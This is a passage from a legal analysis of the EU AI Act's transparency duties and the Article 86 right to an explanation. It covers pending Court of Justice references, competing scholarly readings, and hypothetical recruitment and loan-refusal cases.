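Article 94 of the Court's Rules of Procedure requires a national court that makes a reference to describe the facts and the relevant national law, and to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU provisions relate to that law. Article 53(2) allows the Court to dispose of a manifestly inadmissible request by reasoned order, without the full procedure. The grounds are not specific to AI. In December 2025 the Court also rejected a reference from another Sofia court for lack of detail, in a dispute between Lidl Bulgaria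 and the tax authorities (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

In its order in C-502/25, the Court therefore decided only that it will not answer that request. It did not decide whether a phone bill can be a decision under Article 86, what an explanation must contain or when the right begins to apply. Yettel cannot cite the order as a ruling that its customers have no right to an explanation. The Sofia court has to resolve the dispute itself or send a better request, and courts in other Member States can still ask the same questions.

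The Court of Justice usually accepts references. In SCHUFA, the agency objected that it had already given the woman enough information and erased the score. The Court rejected this objection because questions about EU law are presumed relevant. It refuses to answer only if the question obviously has no bearing on the dispute, is hypothetical, or comes without the facts or law the Court needs to give a useful answer. The reference in C-502/25 had the last of these problems. A fuller reference about Article 86 could still be refused as hypothetical if the system does not yet count as high-risk.

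### DZI: an expert report written with software

The Sofia District Court also asked about Article 86 in Case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. The court's final decision would rest on a report that an expert had prepared using software. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes a program that automatically simulates a road accident from data the expert enters.

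EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on the reference, instead describes the software as doing actuarial arithmetic. A simulation fits the questions better, since one is whether the expert has to compare the result with what probably happened. The developer did not intend the program for the EU market, but the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his professional knowledge.

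The ten questions, which EU Law Radar reproduces, cover the following points:

| Question | What the Sofia court asked |
|---|---|
| 1 | Is the expert's software a high-risk system under the Annex III heading on justice? |
| 2 | Do the EU's cartel rules allow a court to rely on a report made with software that was not intended for the EU market? |
| 3 | May the court use the report only if the expert has manually verified the software's result? |
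| 4 | Do the right to a fair tribunal and the principle of transparency allow the court to rely on a report that the expert has verified? |
| 5 | May the expert use a tool that does not meet European standards after adapting it to them? |
| 6 | Is it enough for human oversight, traceability and explainability that the expert reviewed the result and changed the default settings? |
| 7 | Must the expert give a full account of the algorithm for every calculation and assumption, even elementary ones? |
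| 8 | Does the expert's verification satisfy the right to an explanation? |
| 9 | May a national court ask about a regulation that is in force but does not yet apply? |
| 10 | Does the Act cover legal relationships that began before it applied but still have effects afterwards? |

Questions 3 to 8 all cite Article 86(1), several of them as the source of principles such as traceability and human oversight. The article mentions neither. It requires a deployer to explain a decision to the person affected, and it does not regulate what evidence a court may use. Question 8 also confuses verification with explanation. If the expert has checked the simulation carefully, the court may have good reason to trust it, but the losing insurer still doesn't know how the program reached its result.

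On question 1, the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority "or on their behalf" to help it research and interpret facts and the law. In EU Law Radar's view, a literal reading excludes the expert's software because an expert is not a judicial authority. It adds that the risks behind the entry, namely bias, error and opacity, are the same whoever runs the program. One could also argue that a court-appointed expert acts on the court's behalf, and that a crash simulation helps to interpret facts.

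The word "intended" is a greater obstacle. A general tool for reconstructing accidents is not necessarily intended for courts, even if its results end up in a judgment. If the program only applies formulas that its developers wrote, it may not be an AI system.

EU Law Radar suggests borrowing the test from SCHUFA, which would ask whether the court draws strongly on the software's output. Under that test, the expert's signature would matter little. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the applicant in SCHUFA could not get the information from either company, whereas the parties to a lawsuit can normally question the expert and challenge the report before the judge decides.

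On question 7, EU Law Radar argues that courts can hardly use proprietary software if experts must account for the whole algorithm, but that otherwise the owner's licence terms determine how much anyone can explain. Dun & Bradstreet offers a middle course, at least for the GDPR, because the Court did not require disclosure of the formula or an explanation of every step, and it left disputed trade secrets for an authority or court to examine. Scholars disagree about how far the GDPR rulings apply to Article 86.

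The Court may never reach these issues. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending, and the Court appears not to have decided it as of early December 2026. Smith wrote in May that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could succeed on the basis of Article 86 yet. Question 9 may therefore be the most important of the ten. If the Court answers yes, national courts could obtain interpretations of the high-risk rules before those rules apply in December 2027.

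Otherwise, the first ruling on Article 86 will probably have to come from a dispute that arises after that date. SCHUFA took a little over two years from reference to judgment. Dun & Bradstreet took almost three, partly because the Court suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. At that pace, an applicant who is refused a loan in early 2028 and goes to court would probably not have a ruling from the Court of Justice by the end of 2030.

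## How scholars read the duties on providers and overseers

The Court of Justice has not interpreted Articles 11 to 14 either, so the fullest readings of them come from scholars. They disagree about whether a provider may sell a high-risk system whose individual outputs nobody can explain. Some think it may, as long as it documents and tests the system well and the system's users are competent. Others think the Act in effect requires explanations of individual outputs, because nobody can interpret or override a result without some account of it. A third view is that the answer depends on the purpose of the transparency.

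A recruitment tool illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a hospital group receives 300 applications for nursing posts, ranks them with a tool licensed from a software company, and a recruiter invites the top 20 applicants to an interview. The tool is a large neural network that takes CVs and cover letters as input. Even the company's engineers cannot tell from the network why it ranked one nurse 12th and another 212th. Recruitment is on the Annex III list and the tool profiles people, so the company cannot claim the exemption from high-risk status.

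### Documentation instead of explanation

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argue that the Act neither requires explainable AI nor bans black-box systems. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops methods for making AI outputs understandable to people. A black box is a model like the hospital's, whose workings people cannot follow. Panigutti and colleagues think the Act relies instead on human oversight and transparency, in which they include documentation. Several of them worked at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, so they knew the draft well, but their reading has no official standing.

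The text supports this view well. Articles 11 to 14 do not prescribe any type of model or explanation method. The drafters were specific when they wanted to be, as in requiring two people to verify a biometric match. Annex IV requires providers to record their trade-offs between technical solutions, which implies they have a choice. Panigutti and colleagues add that XAI is still being intensely researched and has technical limitations, and a legislature has good reason not to prescribe a technique that may not work.

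Panigutti and colleagues, however, read the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The final Act added the right to an explanation, the entry on explanation capabilities in the instructions for use, and the link in Recital 72 between the provider's transparency and the deployer's other obligations. These additions weaken their argument but do not defeat it, because the new entry in the instructions applies only "where applicable" and the right to an explanation binds the deployer. The clauses on interpreting and overriding outputs, which matter most to the other side, were already in the draft that Panigutti and colleagues read.

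A short paper by CERRE (2022) reached a similar conclusion about the proposal but was more critical of the draft. It found that the draft ensured "global" explainability, meaning explanations of the system as a whole, through documentation, notices and human control. The draft did not provide for "local" explainability, which would answer a question such as "Why was my loan denied?", although the paper called this the biggest practical challenge for providers and users of algorithms.

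Panigutti and colleagues use AI-based proctoring, software that watches people taking exams for signs of cheating, to show how compliance could work. As Nannini (2024) reports in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, they find that thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures can meet the requirements in this case without XAI methods or a transparent model.

The proctoring example suits the argument rather well, because when the software flags a minute of video, the examiner can watch that minute and see whether somebody else came into the room. The recruiter who sees that a nurse came 212th has nothing similar to check. She can read the nurse's application, but that only tells her what she thinks of it herself.

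### Why overseers may need the reasons for an output

Nannini reads the Act as requiring providers to ensure explanations of both how a system operates and its individual outputs, especially for high-risk uses. He worked from the texts of February and April 2024, so he could take into account the right to an explanation and the new entry in the instructions for use. In his reading, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs, which lets them explain the resulting decisions under Article 86.

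The best argument for his reading comes from the overseer's power to override an output. If the recruiter isn't given any reasons for a ranking, her main way to check it is to assess the application from scratch. The hospital has little use for the tool if she does that for all 300 nurses, but otherwise she will rarely have grounds to override the ranking.

Panigutti and colleagues could reply that she has other options, such as following up a warning in the instructions, for instance about foreign diplomas, or reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications every month. These measures would catch some mistakes, particularly the ones the company already knows about, but they would not help a nurse whose application the tool misread in a way nobody had foreseen.

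Nannini also accepts that the proctoring example demonstrates compliance without XAI methods, which is hard to reconcile with his thesis. If he is right about the example, Articles 13 and 14 cannot require an output-level explanation from every high-risk system, though they may still require one from some. He goes beyond the text in suggesting that the two articles keep outputs contestable "by demanding explanations from providers", since neither gives an affected person a claim against a provider.

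Some technical writers nevertheless treat output-level explanations as part of compliance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking systems against the Act, lists explainability under Article 13 and calls for understandable explanations of model outputs, produced with recognised local methods. A cautious company might test for this, but the Act does not necessarily require it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard format for communicating explanations of individual outputs and argues only that such cards *could help* meet the requirements of Article 13. The deployer could then use the provider's card to prepare its own explanation for the person concerned.

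On Nannini's reading of the AI Act, the software company would have to replace its neural network or stop selling the tool if no available method could explain the network's outputs. He reports that Selbst and Powles reached the same conclusion for the GDPR, suggesting that a system cannot lawfully be used if explaining it is infeasible. But Article 8 of the AI Act softens this, because providers must meet the requirements "taking into account" the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The company can therefore argue that the law does not demand an explanation method if no reliable one exists, though it will find it harder to justify leaving such methods out if they are in common use for recruitment tools.

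### When documentation is not enough

Schnurr also thinks that general information about a system usually makes its outputs interpretable enough, but allows for exceptions. The provider would need a model people can understand, or post-hoc explanations for one they can't, only if a risk cannot be mitigated in any other way.

He urges caution because no method works for every system and more readable models are often less accurate. Interpretability is also hard to measure because it depends on who is trying to understand the output and why, so he doubts that anyone can easily define a sufficient level. He proposes that guidelines or standards identify the uses in each sector that need output-level explanations. Before requiring them, regulators should ask whether a method is feasible, how much it reduces accuracy or fairness, and whether it reduces the risk in question.

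Sometimes another measure may help more than an explanation. Schnurr suggests telling people how uncertain the system is about a particular output. The hospital's tool could mark where the order of its ranking is close to arbitrary, so the recruiter would know that the difference between 20th and 35th place means very little. This information would be specific to the output without explaining it, and she could act on it immediately.

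The weak point in his account is the claim that general information can help people infer why a model produced a specific output. This is plausible for a simple formula, where someone who knows that three years of experience add ten points can work out a good deal about a particular score. It is much less plausible for an opaque system, such as a neural network that reads free text, and Recital 72 gives opaque systems as the reason for requiring transparency.

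In his discussion of accuracy, Schnurr raises a further difficulty with recruitment. A provider can test a diagnostic tool against patients who turned out to have the disease, but there is no agreed way to establish who was the right person to hire. The software company may report that its tool is 90% accurate and mean only that it agrees with past recruiters nine times out of ten. If those recruiters overlooked good nurses who had taken a career break, the tool can score well by overlooking them too. Documentation that relies on such a figure is a poorer substitute for reasons.

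### Explanations that empower and explanations that demonstrate compliance

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, found two kinds of explainability in the Commission's proposal. The "user-empowering" kind enables people to operate a system correctly, and the "compliance-oriented" kind helps verify that the system meets the Act's requirements. The user here is the deployer, so user-empowering explanations empower the hospital and its recruiter, not the nurses.

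They derive both from Article 13(1). Its first sentence, on interpreting the output and using it appropriately, is about empowering the user. The second requires an appropriate type and degree of transparency with a view to compliance. The rules on human oversight also serve the first aim, since the overseer must be able to interpret an output and override it. The technical documentation serves the second, because it lets the provider, and later the authorities, assess whether the system conforms. The two aims overlap in the user's duty, now in Article 26(5), to stop using a system that is likely to present a risk, because the user has to understand what the system is doing to notice the risk in time.

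Philipp Hacker and Jan-Hendrik Passoth similarly sort the law's demands for explanations across several fields. They distinguish transparency that enables people to exercise their rights, technical transparency that helps to improve a model, and protective transparency that reduces the risk of harm. The GDPR's right to information is the standard example of the first. A bank needs technical transparency to check its own credit model for errors, and banking law may require that check even if no customer asks a question.

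The phrase "appropriate type and degree" strongly supports this approach, because it would be odd wording for a duty to explain every output in full, or for one that the same manual could always satisfy. The approach also explains why different recipients get different information under the Act. Nannini draws a similar distinction in his framework. Data scientists who monitor their own system can work with detailed explanations of uncertain accuracy, but a supervisory authority needs explanations that are both detailed and accurate, because liability may depend on them.

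One objection is that the purposes overlap in Article 13(1). The compliance it refers to includes the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers, so an explanation that empowers the recruiter also serves compliance. The more serious objection is that identifying a purpose does not settle how much explanation is required, because the approach leaves open how well the recruiter must be able to interpret a ranking.

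Sovrano and colleagues tried to narrow this down by setting out requirements for a measure of explainability. It should work for every kind of model the Act covers, adapt to the needs of different recipients, and show whether explanations allow someone to assess risks to fundamental rights. The measure and its results should also be accessible and reproducible. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI based on user centric design methodology* likewise recommends judging whether an explanation is meaningful by its audience and purpose. Both proposals would help a company compare two versions of a results screen, but neither specifies how good an explanation has to be.

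Sovrano and colleagues also treat explainability and truth as separate qualities, since a wrong explanation can be clear and well constructed. This distinction is reasonable in philosophy but awkward for the Act, because a clearly stated false reason may lead the recruiter to accept a ranking she would otherwise have questioned.

### A duty without a threshold

Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticise the Act for setting no precise threshold for explainability and leaving the details to bodies such as the AI Office. They approve of involving several expert bodies, but think the Act's silence on so central an issue leaves companies uncertain, and fear that compliance could become a box-ticking exercise. However, they quote the 2021 wording of Article 13, and their statement that the Act does not refer to explainability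 is wrong for the final text. Recital 27 mentions explainability, and the Act requires some providers to describe capabilities relevant to explaining an output.

Chung and colleagues contrast the Act with US law, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. They conclude that this rules out any model that does not let the lender isolate the main factors behind a result. A provider can apply such a rule, but Chung and colleagues acknowledge that it works because it covers only one narrow activity. The Act also has to cover exam marking, asylum applications and medical devices.

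Nannini is more specific about what is missing: the Act contains no measures of whether an explanation is relevant, complete or useful for taking action, and its rules on monitoring systems after sale do not mention explanation quality. He thinks providers could exploit these gaps by offering token transparency while keeping everything of commercial value secret.

Gyevnar and colleagues also find no guidance on how to certify that an algorithm is transparent. They add that many XAI methods would themselves meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so it is unclear whether the ranking model and the program that explains its rankings legally count as one system or two. They would treat them as one, because otherwise it could be hard to say who is responsible if the model works properly but its explanation misleads the recruiter.

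A legal duty can exist without a threshold. EU law often uses words like "sufficient" and "appropriate", which authorities and courts interpret case by case, and Schnurr considers some flexibility essential for a law that applies to so many technologies. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn against reading the Act's transparency requirements as engineering instructions. They suggest asking which design decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the Act is meant to achieve. This is good advice for designers, but it gives companies little help in determining whether they may sell a product.

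Chung and colleagues expect some form of explainability to become a requirement in practice, whatever Article 13 means. They based this partly on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by opaque systems. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal, so companies have one less reason to explain more than the Act requires.

### The transparency owed to authorities

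Market surveillance authorities have fuller access to a high-risk system than its users or the people it affects. Under Article 74, they can obtain the documentation and the data used to train and test the system and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, describes this as "qualified transparency", an idea inspired by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A trusted expert body may inspect everything but must keep it confidential, so companies can protect their secrets from competitors while remaining subject to legal scrutiny.

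Söderlund separates technical opacity from legal opacity. A neural network is technically opaque because people cannot follow its calculations, but even a simple decision tree can be just as opaque to outsiders if its owner treats it as a trade secret. Giving authorities access addresses this legal opacity. In her doctoral thesis, which also covers the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, Söderlund treats transparency towards individuals as still relevant but puts more weight on making transparency towards oversight bodies effective.

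This supports the view of Panigutti and colleagues that the Act relies more on supervision than on explanations, and suggests that much of the protection does not depend on explaining single outputs. An inspector who suspects the hospital's tool of discrimination could run a thousand CVs through it, run them again with only the applicant's sex changed, and compare the rankings. That would reveal a pattern that an individual nurse could not detect even from a good explanation of her own result.

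But Söderlund points to several limits. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and national authorities have a great deal to supervise, so an authority may never look at a given tool. Access does not remove technical opacity either, because an inspector who can see every parameter of a neural network still cannot tell from them why it ranked one nurse 212th. And because authorities supervise products, they are unlikely to reopen one hospital's shortlist because the tool misread a diploma.

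### What each reading would require of the recruitment tool

None of these scholars discusses the hospital's ranking tool, but their readings would have roughly the following consequences for the company that sells it.

| | No mandate (Panigutti and colleagues) | Explanations in effect (Nannini) | Depends on purpose (Sovrano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the recruiter | Instructions on what a rank means, how the company tested the tool and where it is unreliable | The same, plus an account for each nurse of what raised or lowered her rank | The same instructions, plus reasons for individual ranks where she needs them to decide whether to follow the tool |
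| For the authorities | The tool's general logic, design choices and test results | The same, plus a description of how the tool explains its outputs | Enough technical detail to check compliance, which need not suit the recruiter |
| If no method can reliably explain the ranks | The company may sell the tool if it discloses the limitation and supports oversight in other ways | The company has to change the model or give up this use, unless the state of the art excuses it | The answer turns on whether the recruiter can supervise the tool without such reasons |

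Under Schnurr's exception, the company would move from the first column towards the second if explaining individual ranks were the only way to control a serious risk. Discrimination against a whole group is probably not such a risk, since the company can test for it statistically. A one-off misreading of an application is more likely to qualify.

Guidance for this kind of product does not necessarily settle the choice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance checklist for recruitment tools built on large language models. Its first item restates Article 13(1) almost word for word, so a developer can tick it only after deciding what it means for a recruiter to interpret a ranking.

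Panigutti and colleagues are right that the Act contains no general duty to use XAI methods, and the final text does not change that. But Article 13(1) requires that the deployer be able to interpret the output, and documentation does not necessarily achieve this for this tool. A rank alone gives the recruiter nothing to check, and the accuracy figure in the manual mostly measures agreement with earlier recruiters. With only that information, she can learn little more from "212th" than that the tool ranked 211 other people higher. The purpose-based reading best fits the words "appropriate type and degree", and here it leads to much the same conclusion as Nannini's reading.

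It might be enough for the company to show the recruiter which passages of an application counted for or against the nurse, provided it had tested whether those passages actually affected the ranking. It would not have to reveal everything that happened inside the network. The company could also narrow the tool's intended purpose by stating in the instructions that the ranking only sets the order in which recruiters read the applications, and that they must read all 300. A wrong rank would then do less damage, and the recruiter would need fewer reasons to correct it. But the hospital would save less time and might buy a competitor's tool.

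Recruitment tools do not need a certificate from an outside body, so the company is the first to choose among these readings. An authority that disagreed would have to show that recruiters cannot interpret the rankings, and there is no agreed measure of how well they should be able to interpret them.

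## How scholars and consumer groups read the right to explanation

Article 86 requires the deployer to give the affected person an explanation, and a provider does not fulfil that duty by giving its customers reasons for every output. Commentators disagree about how much the deployer has to explain. Some think it must explain its own reasons for relying on the system. Others, including the consumer organisation BEUC, think it must also explain how the system arrived at the output. Commentators also disagree about how many cases the GDPR leaves for Article 86 to cover. The two disputes are connected because Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so the more its content resembles the GDPR's, the less often anyone can use it.

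### The deployer's reasons or the system's logic

Grozdanovski (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Liège who studies how people can prove discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment, makes the fullest case that deployers must explain their own reasons. He argues that the GDPR gives people access to the rationale of an automated output, while Article 86 gives them access to the rationale of a human decision and how much the system shaped it. On his reading, a recruiter would have to tell a rejected applicant why the company uses this particular tool, what it produced, how trustworthy the recruiter judged that output to be, and why the recruiter did or did not follow it.

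He considers this a more realistic duty than the GDPR's. A recruiter can normally explain why she thought a shortlist was correct, but nobody may be able to explain how an opaque model produced a biased shortlist that she never intended. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, which Grozdanovski co-wrote, describes the explanation as a statement of the deployer's reasons that does not, at first sight, extend to the system's inner workings.

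This reading fits the phrase "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" well, but it fits "main elements of the decision taken" less well, because an element of a decision need not be anyone's motive. A missed payment can be a main element of a refusal even if no one at the bank thought about it. Grozdanovski also asks for the deployer's opinion of the output's accuracy, which Article 86 does not mention.

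BEUC, which campaigned for the right during the trilogues, wants explanations to cover much more. Its January 2026 paper lists the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data used, any other inputs, and how the information led to the specific outcome. This would add an output-level explanation to the decision-level one. BEUC argues that people must be able to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. It quotes Margot Kaminski, a US legal scholar, who argued in 2019 that a person's other rights determine what transparency they need. Someone with a right to correct errors must be able to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination must be able to see which factors went into the decision. Kaminski was writing about the GDPR, but has since written about the AI Act with Malgieri in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026).

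Recital 171 supports BEUC on the purpose, because under it the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But BEUC's list closely resembles the references to main parameters and input data that negotiators cut from Parliament's draft, so the drafting history does not help its case. People can usually get a copy of their data under the GDPR, so the dispute is over how the system used that data.

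BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human monitoring. A bank can report on its own monitoring, but information about whether its supplier trained the tool on biased data belongs in the technical documentation, which the bank has no right to see. Article 86 also gives the applicant no claim against the supplier. This weakness in the right is a good reason to take seriously MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, which criticises the right's current formulation and calls for an integrated remedy.

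Nizioł leans towards BEUC's side but doesn't argue for it at length. She expects the black-box problem to make it hard for deployers to state the main elements of a decision, because they may not know which factors the system used. This problem would hardly be an obstacle if deployers only had to report their own reasons.

In practice, the two readings can require similar explanations. Suppose a loan officer has to explain why she relied on a low score. If her screen showed that missed payments had lowered it, and she found those payments in the applicant's bank statements, an honest account of her reasons includes much of what BEUC wants. If she saw only the number, her honest answer is that the bank generally follows the score. The applicant then learns little about the score, but does learn that nobody checked the decision. The applicant could use that answer to argue that the decision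 was automated in substance and therefore requires the stronger explanation that the GDPR provides.

The readings diverge over discrimination, the case Grozdanovski cares about most. A recruiter can give a sincere and complete account of why she trusted a shortlist without knowing that the tool marks people down for career breaks. Her reasons would not help a rejected mother. Grozdanovski describes a disclosure that might help, though he discusses it under the GDPR. If the recruiter disclosed that the tool was trained on past hiring decisions in a sector known for favouring men, the applicant could collect statistics, which the Court of Justice accepts as a basis for presuming discrimination.

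Grozdanovski therefore has the better reading of "role", but he gives too little weight to "main elements". If an output largely determined a decision, the chief factors behind that output are among the decision's "main elements" in any ordinary sense, and omitting them would defeat the purpose in Recital 171. If the output was one consideration among several, the text gives the affected person a much weaker basis for requesting those factors.

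### Whether Dun & Bradstreet carries over

BEUC's main legal argument is that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice found a right to an explanation of automated decisions in the GDPR, is also a guide to deployers' duties under Article 86. It gives three reasons: the Court referred to a right to explanation, which is what Article 86 regulates; it interpreted the word "meaningful", which Article 86 also uses; and it derived the content of the right from the purpose of the law and from fundamental rights, a method that in BEUC's view suits the AI Act equally well. BEUC also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a dispute involving the police, in which the Court ruled that people need enough information to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

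Others also read the AI Act's right to explanation alongside the GDPR. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) observe in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* that the right leaves many legal questions unanswered, and they look to GDPR case law for help. Hospes and colleagues based their study for Austria's consumer ministry on synergies between the two laws because the provisions partly overlap.

BEUC's argument from the wording is weaker than it looks. The Court derived the duty to explain how a controller actually used someone's data largely from the word *logic*, which does not appear in Article 86. The adjective the two provisions share, *meaningful*, concerns how good an explanation has to be, not what it must cover.

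The argument from purpose is stronger, but it needs adjusting because the Court tied the explanation to the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, and Article 86 has no equivalent. The affected person has other rights, such as complaining to an authority or suing for discrimination, and an explanation has to be useful for those. Using them may require different information. For example, a person complaining about missing oversight needs to know what the loan officer did with the score, and learning how a higher income would have changed the score would not help.

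*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* takes a middle position that is easier to defend than BEUC's. It treats the judgment as a useful guideline for how relevant and clear explanations under Article 86 should be, while noting that the two have slightly different objects. On this view, a bank could not answer a request with a formula or forty pages of a manual, or use complexity as an excuse for saying nothing. But it would not automatically have to give a counterfactual about the score. A court would need a basis in Article 86 itself to require one, most plausibly the phrase "main elements".

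### A residual right or a parallel one

In *Right to explanation*, a post on an AI law blog, Radtke concludes that Article 86 adds rather little to the GDPR. He notes that a decision about a specific person practically always involves that person's data, so the GDPR practically always applies. He argues that Article 15 of the GDPR requires a specific explanation, not a general one. The Court had already held, in a case about disclosing who had received someone's data, that Article 15 gives a genuine right of access, unlike the articles on advance information. A request would be pointless if the answer only repeated what the company had already published. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, he thinks, Article 15 broadly covers the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 chiefly adds an explanation of the AI system's role, for instance how several systems interacted, which might help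 someone bring a product liability claim.

Radtke treats Article 86 and the GDPR's rule as having much the same scope. This is a weak step, because only the GDPR's rule is limited to *solely* automated decisions. *SCHUFA* narrowed that difference but did not remove it. AlgoSoc's 2024 article gives the example of public bodies that use an algorithm to pick out possible fraudsters, whom officials then investigate. Many such arrangements will stay outside the GDPR's rule. For the same reason, Nizioł calls Article 86 complementary, and *Déjà vu?* (2025), a law journal article comparing the two rights, also concludes that its protection is complementary. In *Explain Yourself*, Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) describe the GDPR right as covering "automated or semiautomated decisions", which would narrow the gap further. That description is generous, because the provision requires information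 about the logic "at least" for fully automated decisions and does not guarantee it for others.

Radtke is more convincing than his opponents on a smaller point. AlgoSoc and Nizioł both count decisions made without personal data among the gaps that Article 86 fills, and mention anonymous GPS data. But a deployer that decides something about a particular person has to connect the output to that person at some stage. An employer may plan shifts from anonymous footfall figures, but still has to assign the late shift to a particular employee. The gap does exist for companies, whose data are generally not personal, but hardly any use in Annex III concerns them.

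Grozdanovski reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Radtke. He concedes that Article 86(3) appears to give the GDPR priority, but argues that Article 86 can operate as the more specific rule even where a system processes personal data. He reasons from the position of a claimant, who will prefer whichever law offers a useful explanation on easier terms. This is unpersuasive as an interpretation of paragraph 3, because a claimant's convenience does not decide which law applies. His own account of the two rights supports a better argument. If the GDPR covers the system's logic and Article 86 covers the deployer's reasons, the GDPR does not "otherwise provide" the right in Article 86, and a person can use both.

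BEUC cannot make that argument, because it holds that the two rights have much the same content and accepts that Article 86 gives way to the GDPR. Its broad reading of the content therefore means that Article 86 applies in fewer cases. This does not harm consumers where the GDPR right is fuller. BEUC mainly wants guidelines to confirm that Article 86 does not reduce companies' obligations under data protection law, and that people should not receive contradictory explanations under different laws.

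The words "only to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can apply in part, requiring whatever the GDPR explanation leaves out. This reading is close to Radtke's method, even if one disagrees with him about how much is left. Paragraph 3 also refers only to rights under *Union* law. Polish banking law has its own right to an explanation of creditworthiness assessments, which Nizioł considers similar in essence to Article 86. Unless that right implements an EU rule, it does not displace a Polish borrower's right under Article 86.

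### Three refusals of a van loan

Suppose a self-employed courier asks the bank for a loan to buy a van. She is borrowing for her business, so the consumer credit directive does not apply, which leaves the GDPR and Article 86 as the competing sources of a right to explanation. Assume the high-risk rules already cover the bank's scoring tool. It gives her a score of 44, below the bank's cut-off of 50.

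In one version, the software refuses her without anyone looking at the file. The GDPR governs, so she can ask how the tool actually used her data to reach 44 and request that a human look at the case again. Article 86 adds little. The part Radtke leaves to it, the role of the system, can be explained in one sentence because the score decided everything. If the two rights run in parallel, she could also ask why the bank lets the score decide, since somebody chose the cut-off even though no loan officer had reasons for refusing her.

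Now suppose an officer signs every refusal, and over the past year she followed the tool in 98 of 100 cases below the cut-off. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines on the GDPR that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under that test and the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the GDPR probably governs this refusal too.

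The courier would find this hard to prove. Grozdanovski remarks that no reasonable recruiter would admit to having used a shortlist without checking it, and he cites Kaminski's warning that even a rubber stamp might take a decision outside the GDPR's rule. Article 86 is a valuable fallback because it does not require the courier to show how automated the decision was. If the bank insists that its officer made the decision, Article 86 applies and the bank must explain the basis for it. The bank could escape both laws only by maintaining that the score carried no real weight, which is hard to believe after 98 cases out of 100.

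In the last version, the officer goes through the courier's accounts, asks about a client she recently lost, and treats the score of 44 as one consideration among several. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply. The courier can still obtain a copy of her data, but she may not be entitled to an explanation of the logic behind the score. Article 86 applies if the refusal counts as taken "on the basis of" the output. It does on Wendehorst and Dorffner's broad reading, but the word "mainly" in Recital 171 might exclude it. If the article applies, the bank must tell her that the lost client and her low reserves contributed to the refusal, and explain what part the score played alongside them.

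| How the bank refused | Governing law | What the courier can ask for | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | GDPR | How the tool used her data to reach 44; human review | Whether Article 86 adds the bank's reasons for letting the score decide |
| Officer who almost always follows the score | Probably the GDPR, otherwise Article 86 | The same under the GDPR; otherwise the score's role and the main elements of the refusal | Proving that the officer's review was a formality |
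| Officer who weighs the score with other evidence | Article 86 | The score's role and the other main reasons | Whether the score mattered enough, and whether the bank must explain it |

The dispute over content therefore matters most in the last version, where a human took a real part in the decision. Where the decision is automated, the GDPR already requires an explanation of the output, so it matters little whether Article 86 does too. But in the last version, if Article 86 covers only the human's reasons, no other provision requires an explanation of the output. That result is defensible, because the courier has other reasons to respond to, such as the lost client. It is harder to defend if the tool misread her accounts, because the error is then in the only part of the decision she cannot examine.

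### Whether people must know of an effect before they ask

Grozdanovski finds an "Achilles' heel" in the condition that the decision must significantly affect the person, because people would have to know of the effect before they could ask for an explanation. He illustrates this with a case from Arkansas, where a healthcare programme for people on low incomes used a system to sort seriously ill patients and instructed nurses to follow it. Many patients went without care, food or medication. The harm was so obvious that they could easily have shown a significant effect, but this also meant they hardly needed an explanation. A woman whom a recruitment tool leaves off an all-male shortlist badly needs an explanation, but she never sees the shortlist. EU discrimination law does not solve this problem, because the Court held in *Meister* that it creates no specific duty for recruiters to disclose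 how they chose.

Grozdanovski considers two solutions. Authorities could presume a significant effect whenever a deployer uses a high-risk system of a kind known for a certain harm, such as gender bias in recruitment. This would lead to a very large number of requests, since no system has a record free of problems. Alternatively, authorities could require some initial evidence, as discrimination law does, but that would exclude the people whose harm is hidden. Grozdanovski expects the right to apply selectively, in cases where the harm is to some extent visible.

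The text does not require this choice. The *decision* must produce legal effects or significantly affect the person, and a rejected applicant knows that she did not get the job. The guidelines on the same test in the GDPR give e-recruitment without human intervention as an example. Whether the decision adversely affects her rights depends on what she "considers" to be the case. AlgoSoc reads that condition as sparing deployers from having to explain trivial tools, such as software that indexes documents. That purpose is also no reason to demand evidence of discrimination from the applicant.

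She does have to know that a high-risk system played a part. The notice that deployers must send under Article 26(11) should tell her this. If an employer fails to send it, she is in much the same position that Grozdanovski describes, though the cause is the employer's breach of the Act rather than a condition in Article 86.

### Only on request

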